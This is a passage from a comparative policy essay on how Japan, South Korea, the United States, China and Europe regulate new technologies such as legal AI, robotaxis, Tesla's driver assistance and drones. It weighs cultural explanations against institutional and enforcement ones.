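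Japan's Ministry of Justice issued further guidelines, *ビジネス分野におけるＡＩ等法務業務支援サービス提供と弁護士法第７２条の関係について*, on 21 August 2026. Under them, a provider serving businesses generally doesn't break Article 72 if it hasn't designed its product for legal disputes, warns customers not to use it that way and refers them to lawyers. A product built to write court filings without a lawyer remains risky. More than four years after the first inquiry, the courts still make the final decision on what Article 72 allows.

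Nozomu Tsunoda, representing the AI legal technology industry, told the hearing that Japanese society was conservative and that some firms had probably given up. But his own company, LegalOn Technologies, had sold AI contract review since 2019, under the name LegalForce. Lawyers founded both LegalOn and Bengo4.com, and both companies faced the same Japanese statute, so neither national culture nor the culture of the legal profession can explain why LegalOn sold its product while Bengo4.com asked first.

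### South Korea: lists of what is allowed

South Koreans call a rule "positive" if it lists what firms may do and bans the rest, and "negative" if it lists only what they may not do, as an editorial in The Financial News explains (*Lee* 2026). A positive list clearly bans any product that isn't on it, so some of what looks like caution among Korean firms is ordinary compliance.

In July 2025, South Korean President Lee Jae-myung ordered that negative regulation become the principle for advanced new industries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Negative Regulation Should Be the Principle for Advanced New Industries*. He was still arguing for the change on 15 April 2026, when he told a new Regulatory Rationalization Committee that he had "come to believe" advanced industries needed it, the Financial News' *President Lee* (2026) reports. The committee's plan also includes large zones with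 extensive exemptions from regulation, according to MLex's *South Korea moves to rationalize regulatory system under presidential body* (2026). Supporters include the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, whose *Lee's Shift Toward Negative Regulation Could Propel Korea to Global Innovation Leadership* (2025) called the existing rules outdated and permission-based.

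Rewriting statutes may not be enough, because some of the obstacles aren't in them. Busan Metropolitan City has promised to find and improve "shadow regulations", which officials apply although no law contains them. It also requires officials to justify keeping a regulation, and to improve it if they can't. Officials may have their own reasons to refuse. Koreans use the term "proactive administration" for officials using their discretion to help the public instead of avoiding blame. When a civilian member of Lee's committee raised concerns about it, Lee replied that he had struggled with the problem all his life, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Declares "Regulatory Transformation"*.

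The van-hailing service Tada shows that some Korean firms don't wait. It started in 2018, relying on an exception that let companies rent out 11- to 15-seat vans with drivers. Taxi drivers protested, and prosecutors charged its executives with running an illegal taxi business. A court acquitted them in February 2020. Within weeks the National Assembly narrowed the exception, and Tada shut the service down. A firm that saw this could reasonably wait next time, whatever its legal culture.

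### The United States: launching first and going to court later

In *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), the political scientist Robert Kagan describes how Americans rely on lawyers and lawsuits for much of what officials do in other countries. They fight over policy in court, private citizens and companies bring many of the cases, and litigation is costly and its outcomes hard to predict. Kagan traces this mainly to the structure of government. Americans came to expect strong protection from harm, but their political system divides power among many agencies, courts and states, so they sue to get that protection.

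In such a system a firm often can't get clearance in advance, because no single official can promise that a state attorney general, a competitor or an injured customer won't sue. The firm then treats a fine or a settlement as a cost of doing business. In 2012 California's transport regulator fined the ride-hailing companies Uber, Lyft and SideCar $20,000 each for operating without the permits it required. They kept operating, and in 2013 the regulator created a new type of permit for them. In 2016, when investors valued Uber at more than $60 billion, Pennsylvania fined it $11.4 million for operating without authorisation.

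Japan and American states both forbid people to practise law without a licence, so their treatment of legal software can be compared. Tsunoda told the Japanese hearing that one American start-up had raised about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion) to build legal AI and faced almost no legal limits on what it could offer. But such companies sell to law firms as well as businesses, and a Japanese company could also sell to lawyers who used the software as an aid, so the difference between the countries is smaller than this example suggests.

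### China: tolerance, then sudden restriction

Chinese local governments often let companies try things that national law doesn't clearly allow. *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (Heilmann 2008) describes the method. Local officials test a policy with informal backing from national leaders, who may then adopt it for the whole country or drop it. Officials can be promoted if the test succeeds, and the central government can disown it if it fails. A company in this system can launch a product without a statute that allows it, as long as an official is willing to protect the company.

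In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains why this tolerance can end abruptly. Lower officials are reluctant to act against a growing industry until they know the top leadership wants them to, so problems build up. Once the leadership signals its displeasure, many agencies act at once to show loyalty, and few institutions can restrain them. When the damage to the economy becomes obvious, the leadership signals again and the agencies ease off.

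The ride-hailing company Didi went through the whole cycle. It started in 2012, and the government legalised ride-hailing nationally in 2016. Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the internet regulator announced a security review, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in 2022 and returned to the app stores in January 2023. (China's freeze on robotaxi permits in 2026 is a more recent restriction.)

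Chinese firms, like American firms, proceed until forbidden, but they face a different risk. An American firm can usually appeal to a court and keep selling while it waits for a decision. A Chinese firm is less likely to win in court, so it has a reason to grow quickly while officials are tolerant and to stay on good terms with them.

### Can a culture score predict who waits?

The best-known measure of a nation's attitude to uncertainty comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analysed surveys of IBM employees from the late 1960s and early 1970s. His uncertainty-avoidance index combines three questions. They ask whether an employee should ever break company rules, how long the employee plans to stay and how often the employee feels nervous at work. In *Culture's Consequences*, Hofstede calculates it as

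UAI = 300 − 30 · R − S − 40 · N

where R is the average answer on rules (lower means stronger agreement that nobody should break them), S is the percentage who plan to leave within five years, and N is the average answer on nervousness (lower means more nervous). Countries with anxious, rule-minded employees who want to stay put therefore score high.

Japan scores 92 and South Korea 85, against 46 for the United States and 30 for China. These scores match the usual stereotypes but aren't much evidence. If we labelled two of the four countries as cautious and assigned the scores at random, the cautious countries would get the two highest scores one time in six.

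The match disappears when we compare more countries on a specific rule. Car approval is a good test because countries regulate it differently.

| Country | Uncertainty avoidance | Must an authority approve a car model before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 92 | Yes |
| France | 86 | Yes |
| South Korea | 85 | No |
| Germany | 65 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 53 | Yes |
| United States | 46 | No |
| United Kingdom | 35 | Yes |
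| China | 30 | Yes |
| Denmark | 23 | Yes |

Denmark and China have the lowest scores and require carmakers to get approval, while South Korea has one of the highest and lets them certify themselves. South Korea adopted self-certification in 2003 after agreeing to it in trade talks with the United States, and Denmark's rule comes from the EU. These rules came more from trade and treaties than from national temperament.

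The index has other problems. Brendan McSweeney (2002), in *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences*, objects that employees of one company can't represent a nation, and that some samples were tiny, such as the 37 people in the first Pakistan survey. China's score is an estimate that Hofstede added after the original results. Countries that score high on his index also tend to score low on uncertainty avoidance in practice, as measured by GLOBE, a later international study of managers. Even if the index were sound, it would measure how employees feel about rules and work, not how companies respond to unclear law.

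### Are the Japanese reluctant to use the law?

In *Dispute Resolution in Contemporary Japan* (1963), the Japanese sociologist of law Takeyoshi Kawashima argued that Japanese people thought of duties as flexible and dependent on relationships, not as fixed by legal rights. He thought they saw suing someone as picking a public quarrel, and so preferred to settle privately. He expected this attitude to weaken as the country modernised.

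The American legal historian John Haley challenged the view that Japanese people avoid lawsuits because of an old cultural aversion in *The Myth of the Reluctant Litigant* (1978). He pointed out that they had filed more civil lawsuits per head during some periods before the Second World War than after it. If the aversion were fading with modernisation, litigation should have risen. Haley argued instead that suing had become unattractive because the country had few judges, the government tightly limited the number of new lawyers, cases dragged on, and courts had weak powers to make losers comply.

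Later research mostly supports Haley. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato's *The Rational Litigant* (1989) found that families who settled out of court after fatal traffic accidents received roughly what a judge would have awarded. Because Japanese courts were predictable, both sides knew the likely result and saved the cost of a trial. People can therefore avoid court because they take the law seriously, not because they dislike it.

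Litigation rose sharply in Japan in the 1990s. In *The Unreluctant Litigant?* (2006), Tom Ginsburg and Glenn Hoetker compared prefectures and linked the rise to more lawyers, simpler court procedure and the economic slump. National culture could hardly have changed that quickly.

Kawashima's theory concerns people suing each other, so refuting it doesn't prove that Japanese companies treat unclear regulations like everyone else. But Haley's argument fits the contract software case well. Only a court could settle what Article 72 meant, and Ishida found it hard to imagine prosecutors bringing a technology company to trial over it. A Japanese company that went ahead might never get an answer, so its main risk was probably that customers would worry they were buying something illegal, rather than that it would be convicted.

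Culture may still affect the institutions themselves, since a society that dislikes open conflict may choose to have few lawyers. But this is hard to use as a general explanation, because Haley's evidence shows the same society litigating more under different institutions.

### What else differs between countries

Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides legal culture, and those differences can change every part of the previous section's launch calculation even if firms in both countries have the same attitudes.

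- **Market size:** A firm that launches first in the United States or China can reach hundreds of millions of customers, so it earns more by launching early and loses more to rivals if it waits.
- **Liability law:** American juries can award punitive damages, and lawyers often work for a share of the winnings. Japanese courts don't award punitive damages, so a Japanese firm has less to fear from customers and, by comparison, more to fear from officials.
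- **Enforcement capacity:** If a regulator has too few staff to notice a violation, even a cautious firm may discover that nothing happens when it goes ahead.
- **Industrial policy:** When a government has invested in an industry or wants a national champion, the firm's risk of a ban is lower. In China it may rise again once the government's priorities change.
- **Incumbents and start-ups:** Established companies have more to lose from a ban than start-ups do, and they may also lobby against newcomers, as Korean taxi drivers did against Tada.

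A simple ranking of four countries can't show which of at least six explanations, including culture, is right. Researchers have to find cases in which most of these factors stay the same.

### Three ways to separate culture from enforcement

*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) studies how diplomats from different countries responded to the same parking rules before and after enforcement changed. Until late 2002, immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking tickets, and those from more corrupt countries ran up more unpaid tickets. The city then began to remove the diplomatic plates of cars with more than three unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98%. Habits from home did matter, but mostly when violations went unpunished. The rule was clear and the offenders were individuals, so the result may not carry over fully to firms and unclear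 laws.

The European Union allows a similar comparison among companies, because its directives give member states common rules that national authorities enforce differently. In *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2016) studied two directives, one on market abuse and one on corporate disclosure. Shares became easier to trade once the rules took effect, and the gains were larger in countries that implemented them more strictly and in countries where regulation was already strong. The second pattern could reflect better-staffed regulators or a habit of compliance, so culture can't be ruled out.

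Kagan and Lee Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters* (2000) collects case studies of multinational companies that ran similar operations in the United States and other countries, including Japan. The companies generally met similar standards of protection everywhere. In the United States, however, they faced more detailed rules, harsher penalties and higher legal costs, and became more defensive towards regulators. A company's caution therefore depends partly on how officials treat it.

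Uber was about as willing to proceed in Asia as in California, but the results depended on the country. It introduced rides with private drivers in Seoul in 2014. The city offered rewards for reporting its drivers, prosecutors indicted its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, and Uber withdrew the service in March 2015. That same month Japan's transport ministry told Uber to stop a trial in Fukuoka that had begun only weeks earlier, and Uber complied. But Uber is an extreme case, and a company that expands abroad isn't typical of firms at home. Comparing Uber with a Japanese company operating in America would further test the cultural explanation.

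A third approach is to compare how regulators respond to the same failure. After the second Boeing 737 Max crash on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. American regulators let it fly again in November 2020 and European ones in January 2021, while Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. On Hofstede's index, China is much more comfortable with uncertainty than the United States, yet it was the first of the three to ground the aircraft and the last to resume flights. Industrial policy could explain this just as well as caution, because China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing aircraft. A fair test would need many failures, including some in each country's own products.

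## What happened to driverless cars under each approach?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs about 4,000 driverless cars in the United States. Roughly half are in California, where Waymo needed permits from two state agencies before it could charge passengers. Germany legalised driverless cars in 2021 and Japan in 2023, but neither has a fleet close to that size. Approval rules have affected when companies launched and what happened to them after a failure, but they don't explain why some countries have many more driverless cars than others.

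Engineers grade automated cars by level. At Level 2 the system steers and brakes while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in ordinary weather. Robotaxis are Level 4 cars that carry paying passengers, while the versions of Tesla's FSD on sale in Europe and China are Level 2.

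### Who has to approve a driverless car

No American federal agency approves a driverless car before it enters service. The maker certifies it like any other car, and a maker that can't meet a federal standard may ask NHTSA for an exemption, usually for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Congress has never passed a safety law for driverless cars. Bills failed in 2017 and 2021, and the latest one was still a draft in May 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

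American states decide whether to allow driverless cars on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission issues another for carrying passengers. Arizona's governor allowed testing by executive order in 2015 and required no special permit. Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017 and barred its cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 it added a requirement for state authorisation, which relies largely on the operator's own statements.

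Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. California allowed it to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023, nearly three years later. Some of that gap is because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive on.

A 2022 European Union regulation lets national authorities type-approve fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. Germany's 2021 law requires the federal motor authority to approve the vehicle and a state authority to approve the area where it will drive. The operator must also employ someone who can shut the vehicle down remotely.

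Japan similarly requires two approvals. Under rules in force since April 2023, the transport ministry must approve the vehicle, and the prefecture's public safety commission must permit the service after consulting the local mayor. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a company, not the passenger, responsible for how the car drives. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027 and to set up a permit scheme for pilots before then.

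China's ministries set the terms for trials, and cities issue most of the permits. A company moves from road tests to "demonstration operations" with paying passengers and then to commercial service. Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, won a demonstration licence in October 2026. *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026) described demonstration operations as the last major test before commercial approval. *Tesla Cybercab set for static displays in Beijing and Shanghai* (Monika, 2026) reports that even the established services stay inside designated zones and that many still need safety staff.

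| | Approval before driverless service | Cars in public service |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No federal approval; permits in some states | About 4,000 Waymos in 15 metropolitan areas (October 2026), plus a smaller Tesla fleet |
| **China** | City permits under national trial rules | Hundreds of Baidu cars in more than a dozen cities (April 2026); about 1,000 each for Pony.ai and WeRide, some of them abroad (early 2026) |
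| **Germany** | Federal approval of the vehicle, state approval of the area | Trials with safety staff (end of 2025) |
| **Japan** | Ministry approval of the vehicle, prefectural permission for the service | Mostly slow shuttles and buses on about ten routes (2025) |
| **United Kingdom** | National authorisation or a pilot permit | Trials with safety staff (October 2026) |

The American total comes from *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), which reports that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Waymo doesn't publish a count for each city, but Bloomberg estimated that in September San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900, Phoenix more than 500 and Austin more than 300 (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). California, the state that demands the most paperwork, therefore has the most robotaxis. *Waymo's California Rides Hit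 A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites data from the state regulator showing 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in September, about 51,000 a day.

Permits didn't keep Waymo's cars out of California, though they probably didn't attract them. Waymo's parent company and many of its engineers are there, and San Francisco and Los Angeles are rich, crowded markets. China also requires permits at every stage, and Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, has driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

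### Why early laws produced small fleets

Germany's law was one of the first in the world to cover regular service without a driver. More than four years later, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA was still testing its self-driving vans in Hamburg with safety staff on board. Japan's first Level 4 service began in May 2023 in the small town of Eiheiji, with carts that travel at about 12 kilometres an hour along two kilometres of a former railway line. The government had hoped for services in about 50 places by fiscal year 2025.

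Both countries created a legal path for driverless cars before they had a company ready to use it at scale. Honda planned to start a robotaxi service in Tokyo in 2026 with General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, but the plan ended because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, not because of Japanese law. Robotaxis are also expensive. Waymo raised $5 billion of debt in autumn 2026 to pay for its expansion, and few European or Japanese developers could borrow that much.

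The rules may still have slowed deployment. A company that needs approval for each area can't expand quickly from one city to the next, and a European operator with one model, limited to 1,500 vehicles a year, would need almost three years to match Waymo's present fleet. But no operator has come near that limit, so it can't explain current fleet sizes.

Foreign companies are now preparing to enter these markets. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists Japan, Germany and England among Waymo's planned markets. Baidu began trials in north-west London in July 2026 with safety staff on board, and *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that public rides in 2027 depend on British approval. The shortage of developers will look like the better explanation for the small fleets if these services grow quickly,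 and the approval process will look like the better one if they stall despite working technology and plenty of money.

### Uber leaves California for Arizona

Companies that run into a strict rule in one American state can often move to another. On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with employees behind the wheel. California required a $150 test permit, which about 20 companies already held. Uber argued that it didn't need one because the rule covered only cars that could drive without a person monitoring them, and its cars still needed monitoring.

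That was a real ambiguity, and Uber pointed out that Tesla's driver-assistance system needed no permit. But Uber was also testing cars it meant to make driverless, and on the first day a camera recorded one of them running a red light. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them and mocked California's bureaucracy. In the earlier launch calculation, L, the loss from a ban, was tiny for Uber because another state was ready to take the cars.

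On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate anyone, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

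Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

The safety operator could have stopped the car but was watching a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB traced all of this to an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's self-driving division, which had no safety manager. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing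 factor, and recommended that the state require developers to submit a safety plan before testing.

The accident that killed Herzberg could also have happened in San Francisco, despite California's permit rule. Uber got a California permit in March 2017, after it stopped contesting the requirement. The permit required trained test drivers, insurance and crash reports, but nobody at the DMV checked how the software classified pedestrians or whether one operator was enough.

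Not everyone who tested in Arizona behaved like Uber. Waymo drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 and most of 2020 and reported no crash with severe or life-threatening injuries. Arizona left safety to each company's judgment, so the results depended on the company. The state's leniency may also have attracted the companies least willing to answer questions elsewhere. If so, comparing crashes in strict and lenient states would not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of companies' choices about where to test.

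Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it put two operators in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Two fleets that stopped in the road

On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars sat in junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo had between 800 and 1,000 cars in the city at the time, and the stopped ones blocked streets and emergency vehicles.

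Waymo paused the service overnight, explained the cause within days and changed the software. City officials held a hearing on 2 March. Gioino reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that police and firefighters had become "default roadside assistance" for the cars. No regulator suspended Waymo, and the city couldn't have done so, because the two state agencies control robotaxi permits in California.

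On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan stopped where they were, some of them on elevated expressways. According to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), one passenger spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey and didn't dare get out into the traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other cars hitting the stationary ones from behind. Police suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system and said they should have been able to pull over without it.

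Baidu's service in Wuhan closed the next day. Three national agencies called in officials from the cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own operations. Then the government stopped issuing permits nationwide, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, so no company could add robotaxis, begin a new test project or enter a new city. Existing services elsewhere continued, including those of Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide, but Baidu's failure stopped the rivals from expanding.

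The freeze lasted about three months. According to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), China was authorising robotaxis again by 23 July. Momenta, a Chinese developer, soon had a test licence in Shenzhen. Baidu's cars returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

On 4 August the industry ministry published China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars. Makers must manage safety from design to daily operation, and must test in simulation, on closed courses and on real roads before they deploy (Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). The standard takes effect in July 2027. The ministry had probably begun work on it before the Wuhan failure, since that was only four months earlier and a national standard usually takes longer to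 write.

This looks like the pattern Angela Huyue Zhang describes in *High Wire*, in which Chinese officials tolerate an industry, clamp down suddenly and then relent. Still, the regulators weren't responding to the same event:

- **Cause:** A city-wide power cut set off the San Francisco stoppage, while the fault in Wuhan seems to have been Baidu's own.
- **Danger:** Passengers in Wuhan were stuck on fast elevated roads, and other drivers apparently ran into the cars.
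- **Explanation:** Waymo said what had gone wrong and what it had changed. In September Baidu had still not published the cause, according to FintecDaily, and a regulator that doesn't know why 100 cars stopped can't rule out that 1,000 others will.
- **History:** Wuhan residents had protested against Baidu's cars in 2024, fearing that taxi drivers would lose their jobs, and the government had already frozen permits once, from late 2024 until early 2025, to calm them.

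American regulators can also be severe. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, within weeks of a crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. But California punished only the company that failed, and Waymo kept operating, whereas China stopped the growth of a whole industry while it looked for the problem. China's approach makes sense if every fleet might have the same fault, but it also gives a careful company less reason to be careful, since it will share the punishment for a rival's mistake.

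Baidu lost four months of business in one of its most important cities and returned first to the outskirts. Waymo lost about a day, and by September its San Francisco fleet had grown to more than 1,200 cars.

### One Tesla, three sets of launch dates

Tesla sells similar cars nearly everywhere, so its launches allow a more controlled comparison between countries. Its driver-assistance software reached customers in the United States, Europe and China years apart.

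| | Supervised driver assistance | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Selected drivers in October 2020, all North American buyers from November 2022 | Austin in June 2025; the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, in September 2026 |
| **Europe** | Netherlands on 10 April 2026, twelve EU countries by December | None |
| **China** | Reduced version in February 2025, suspended in March; upgrade from 4 December 2026 | None |

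In the United States, Tesla released its driver-assistance software without seeking permission, and regulators dealt with the problems afterwards. Tesla used software updates to carry out two recalls, one in 2022 of about 54,000 cars because the software rolled through stop signs, and one in 2023 of about 363,000 more because of how the software behaved at junctions. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of nearly 2.9 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road.

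Tesla took the same approach to robotaxis where it could. It began in Austin in June 2025, when Texas required no permit, with an employee in the passenger seat. A month later it opened a service in the San Francisco Bay Area using the same software, but with the employee at the wheel, because it had no California permit to carry passengers without a driver. California's revocation of Uber's registrations had already shown what could happen to a company that did not comply.

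In Europe, Tesla first had to convince the Dutch authority, RDW. RDW ran more than 1,000 tests over more than 3,000 hours and checked data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It also compared test cars using the software with recent Teslas without it. Since then, RDW has required monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the software installed, "without any relevant incidents", in RDW's words.

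Other EU countries could recognise the Dutch approval at once or wait for a common vote. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had all recognised it by mid-June (Shahan, 2026, *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*). This is another test of the culture scores in the last section. Belgium has one of the highest uncertainty-avoidance scores in the world (94) and Denmark one of the lowest (23), yet they accepted the same software under the same law within weeks of each other.

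The EU vote on Tesla's assisted driving technology has been delayed. In March, Tesla hoped for EU-wide approval over the summer (Sterling, 2026). Finland's transport agency later expected a vote in October, but it is now set for 15 December. Approval requires the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister supports approval, and France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

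Prior approval didn't settle every safety question. The version that RDW approved allowed the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. In November, RDW accepted Tesla's request to reduce that margin to 10% (Afonso 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In measurements in Brussels, the car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of 30 km/h road (San Vicente 2026, *L'Europe vote le 15 décembre sur le FSD de Tesla*). European regulators, like American ones, changed the software after the public had begun using it.

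ETSC, the road-safety group, wants governments to vote against the exemption. Its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that a yes vote would require the European Commission to propose changes to the general rules, so a closed committee's decision about one company would become policy for every carmaker. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says it can't publish everything because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Dutch drivers have to trust its summary, whereas American drivers can read NHTSA's recall notices.

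Tesla's path in China was longer and harder to predict. In 2021 it opened a data centre in Shanghai to keep data from Chinese cars in the country, which many people took as preparation for FSD. It released a reduced version for city streets in February 2025, then began a month-long free trial in March but suspended it early. Tesla's executives then predicted approval in February or March 2026, and later in the third quarter, according to *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (林, 2026). The upgrade arrived on 4 December.

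The Chinese carmaker BYD and several Chinese brands that use Huawei's technology had already put driver assistance for city streets into many models, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). So China's approval system held back Tesla, an American company that collects detailed video of Chinese streets at a time of tension between the two governments, rather than driver assistance in general. Tesla's sales in China fell 15% in the first ten months of 2026, while the whole electric-car market fell 4.7%. The missing software may be one reason, though Tesla also had ageing models and cheaper rivals.

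The Cybercab shows the contrast between the two defaults most clearly. It began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, and Texas records show 45 Cybercabs. Two weeks later Tesla displayed the same model in Beijing and Shanghai. As Monika explains, it can't be registered to drive in China, which has no detailed rules for admitting a car without a steering wheel.

The rules explain only part of the gap between the dates, because the software differed between markets and Tesla may have applied late. Europeans who waited until 2026 missed five years of the product, when it was at its worst.

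### Whether crash rates can settle the argument

If one approach produced safer driverless cars, its crash rates should be lower. The best peer-reviewed figures come from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. They also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 96% fewer between vehicles at junctions.

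Companies must report even minor robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore focused on crashes bad enough to cause an injury or open an airbag, and adjusted the human figures for injuries that never reach the police. The reductions are large enough that modest errors in this adjustment wouldn't reverse them. Deaths can't be compared yet, because American drivers kill about 1.26 people per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles even with ordinary drivers.

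Independent researchers have tried to check the safety of driverless cars with public crash records. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched about 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with more than 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Automated cars did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times higher at dawn and dusk and twice as high when turning. Because the study compares crashes without measuring miles driven, it can show which conditions are relatively hard for the cars but not how often they crash.

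Nobody has published an equivalent study of a Chinese fleet. Baidu said in late 2025 that its driverless cars averaged one airbag deployment per 10.14 million kilometres, but Baidu chose the measure and outsiders can't inspect the crashes. The figure is also hard to compare with Waymo's, because Waymo counts an airbag in any vehicle in the collision and Baidu doesn't say whether it does the same. Chinese robotaxis also keep to zones that the authorities have selected, and a fleet on wide suburban roads should have fewer crashes than one in central San Francisco, whoever regulates it.

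The Dutch figures for Tesla cover too little driving to show whether its system causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. If a fleet has no incidents in 24 million kilometres, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about one per 8 million. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle kilometres, so ordinary drivers would probably also have covered that distance without killing anyone. RDW also doesn't define a "relevant" incident, and a human driver was supervising throughout. Tesla's American claim that FSD is ten times safer than a human driver is weaker still, since Reuters found that the company had exaggerated the statistics it used to lobby European regulators.

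We therefore can't rank the American, European and Chinese approaches by crash rate. A fair comparison would need one definition of a crash, independent access to the records and a benchmark of human drivers on the same roads. California comes closest to meeting those conditions, and its Waymo fleet appears to be much safer than human drivers. Even there, injury-crash statistics leave out failures in which nobody is hit, such as the night in December 2025 when driverless cars blocked San Francisco's streets.

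## What happened to drones and delivery robots?

American companies can sell driverless cars without federal approval, but for years they couldn't lawfully fly a small camera drone for money. French companies could, under national rules that took effect in 2012. Start-ups put delivery robots on San Francisco's pavements without asking permission, while Japanese and South Korean companies spent years in supervised trials. A country's approach to one technology is therefore a poor guide to its approach to the next, which depends more on the law each regulator has to apply.

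### America's ban on paid drone flights

In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, published voluntary guidance advising model aircraft hobbyists to stay below 400 feet and away from spectators. Some companies later relied on this guidance for paid work. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), a policy notice, barred them from doing so and prohibited anyone from flying a drone "without specific authority". Companies needed an airworthiness certificate, but the FAA was issuing only experimental ones, of which it had issued five. These didn't allow paid flights, so companies had no way to get permission for paid work.

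The ban depended on whether the operator was paid, not on how dangerous the flight was. A hobbyist could photograph a house from a drone, but an estate agent's photographer couldn't use the same drone to do so. The FAA itself later rejected this reasoning. When ski resorts and other industries asked for special treatment in 2016, it answered that safety depends on how a drone flies and "not the purpose for which the operation is conducted".

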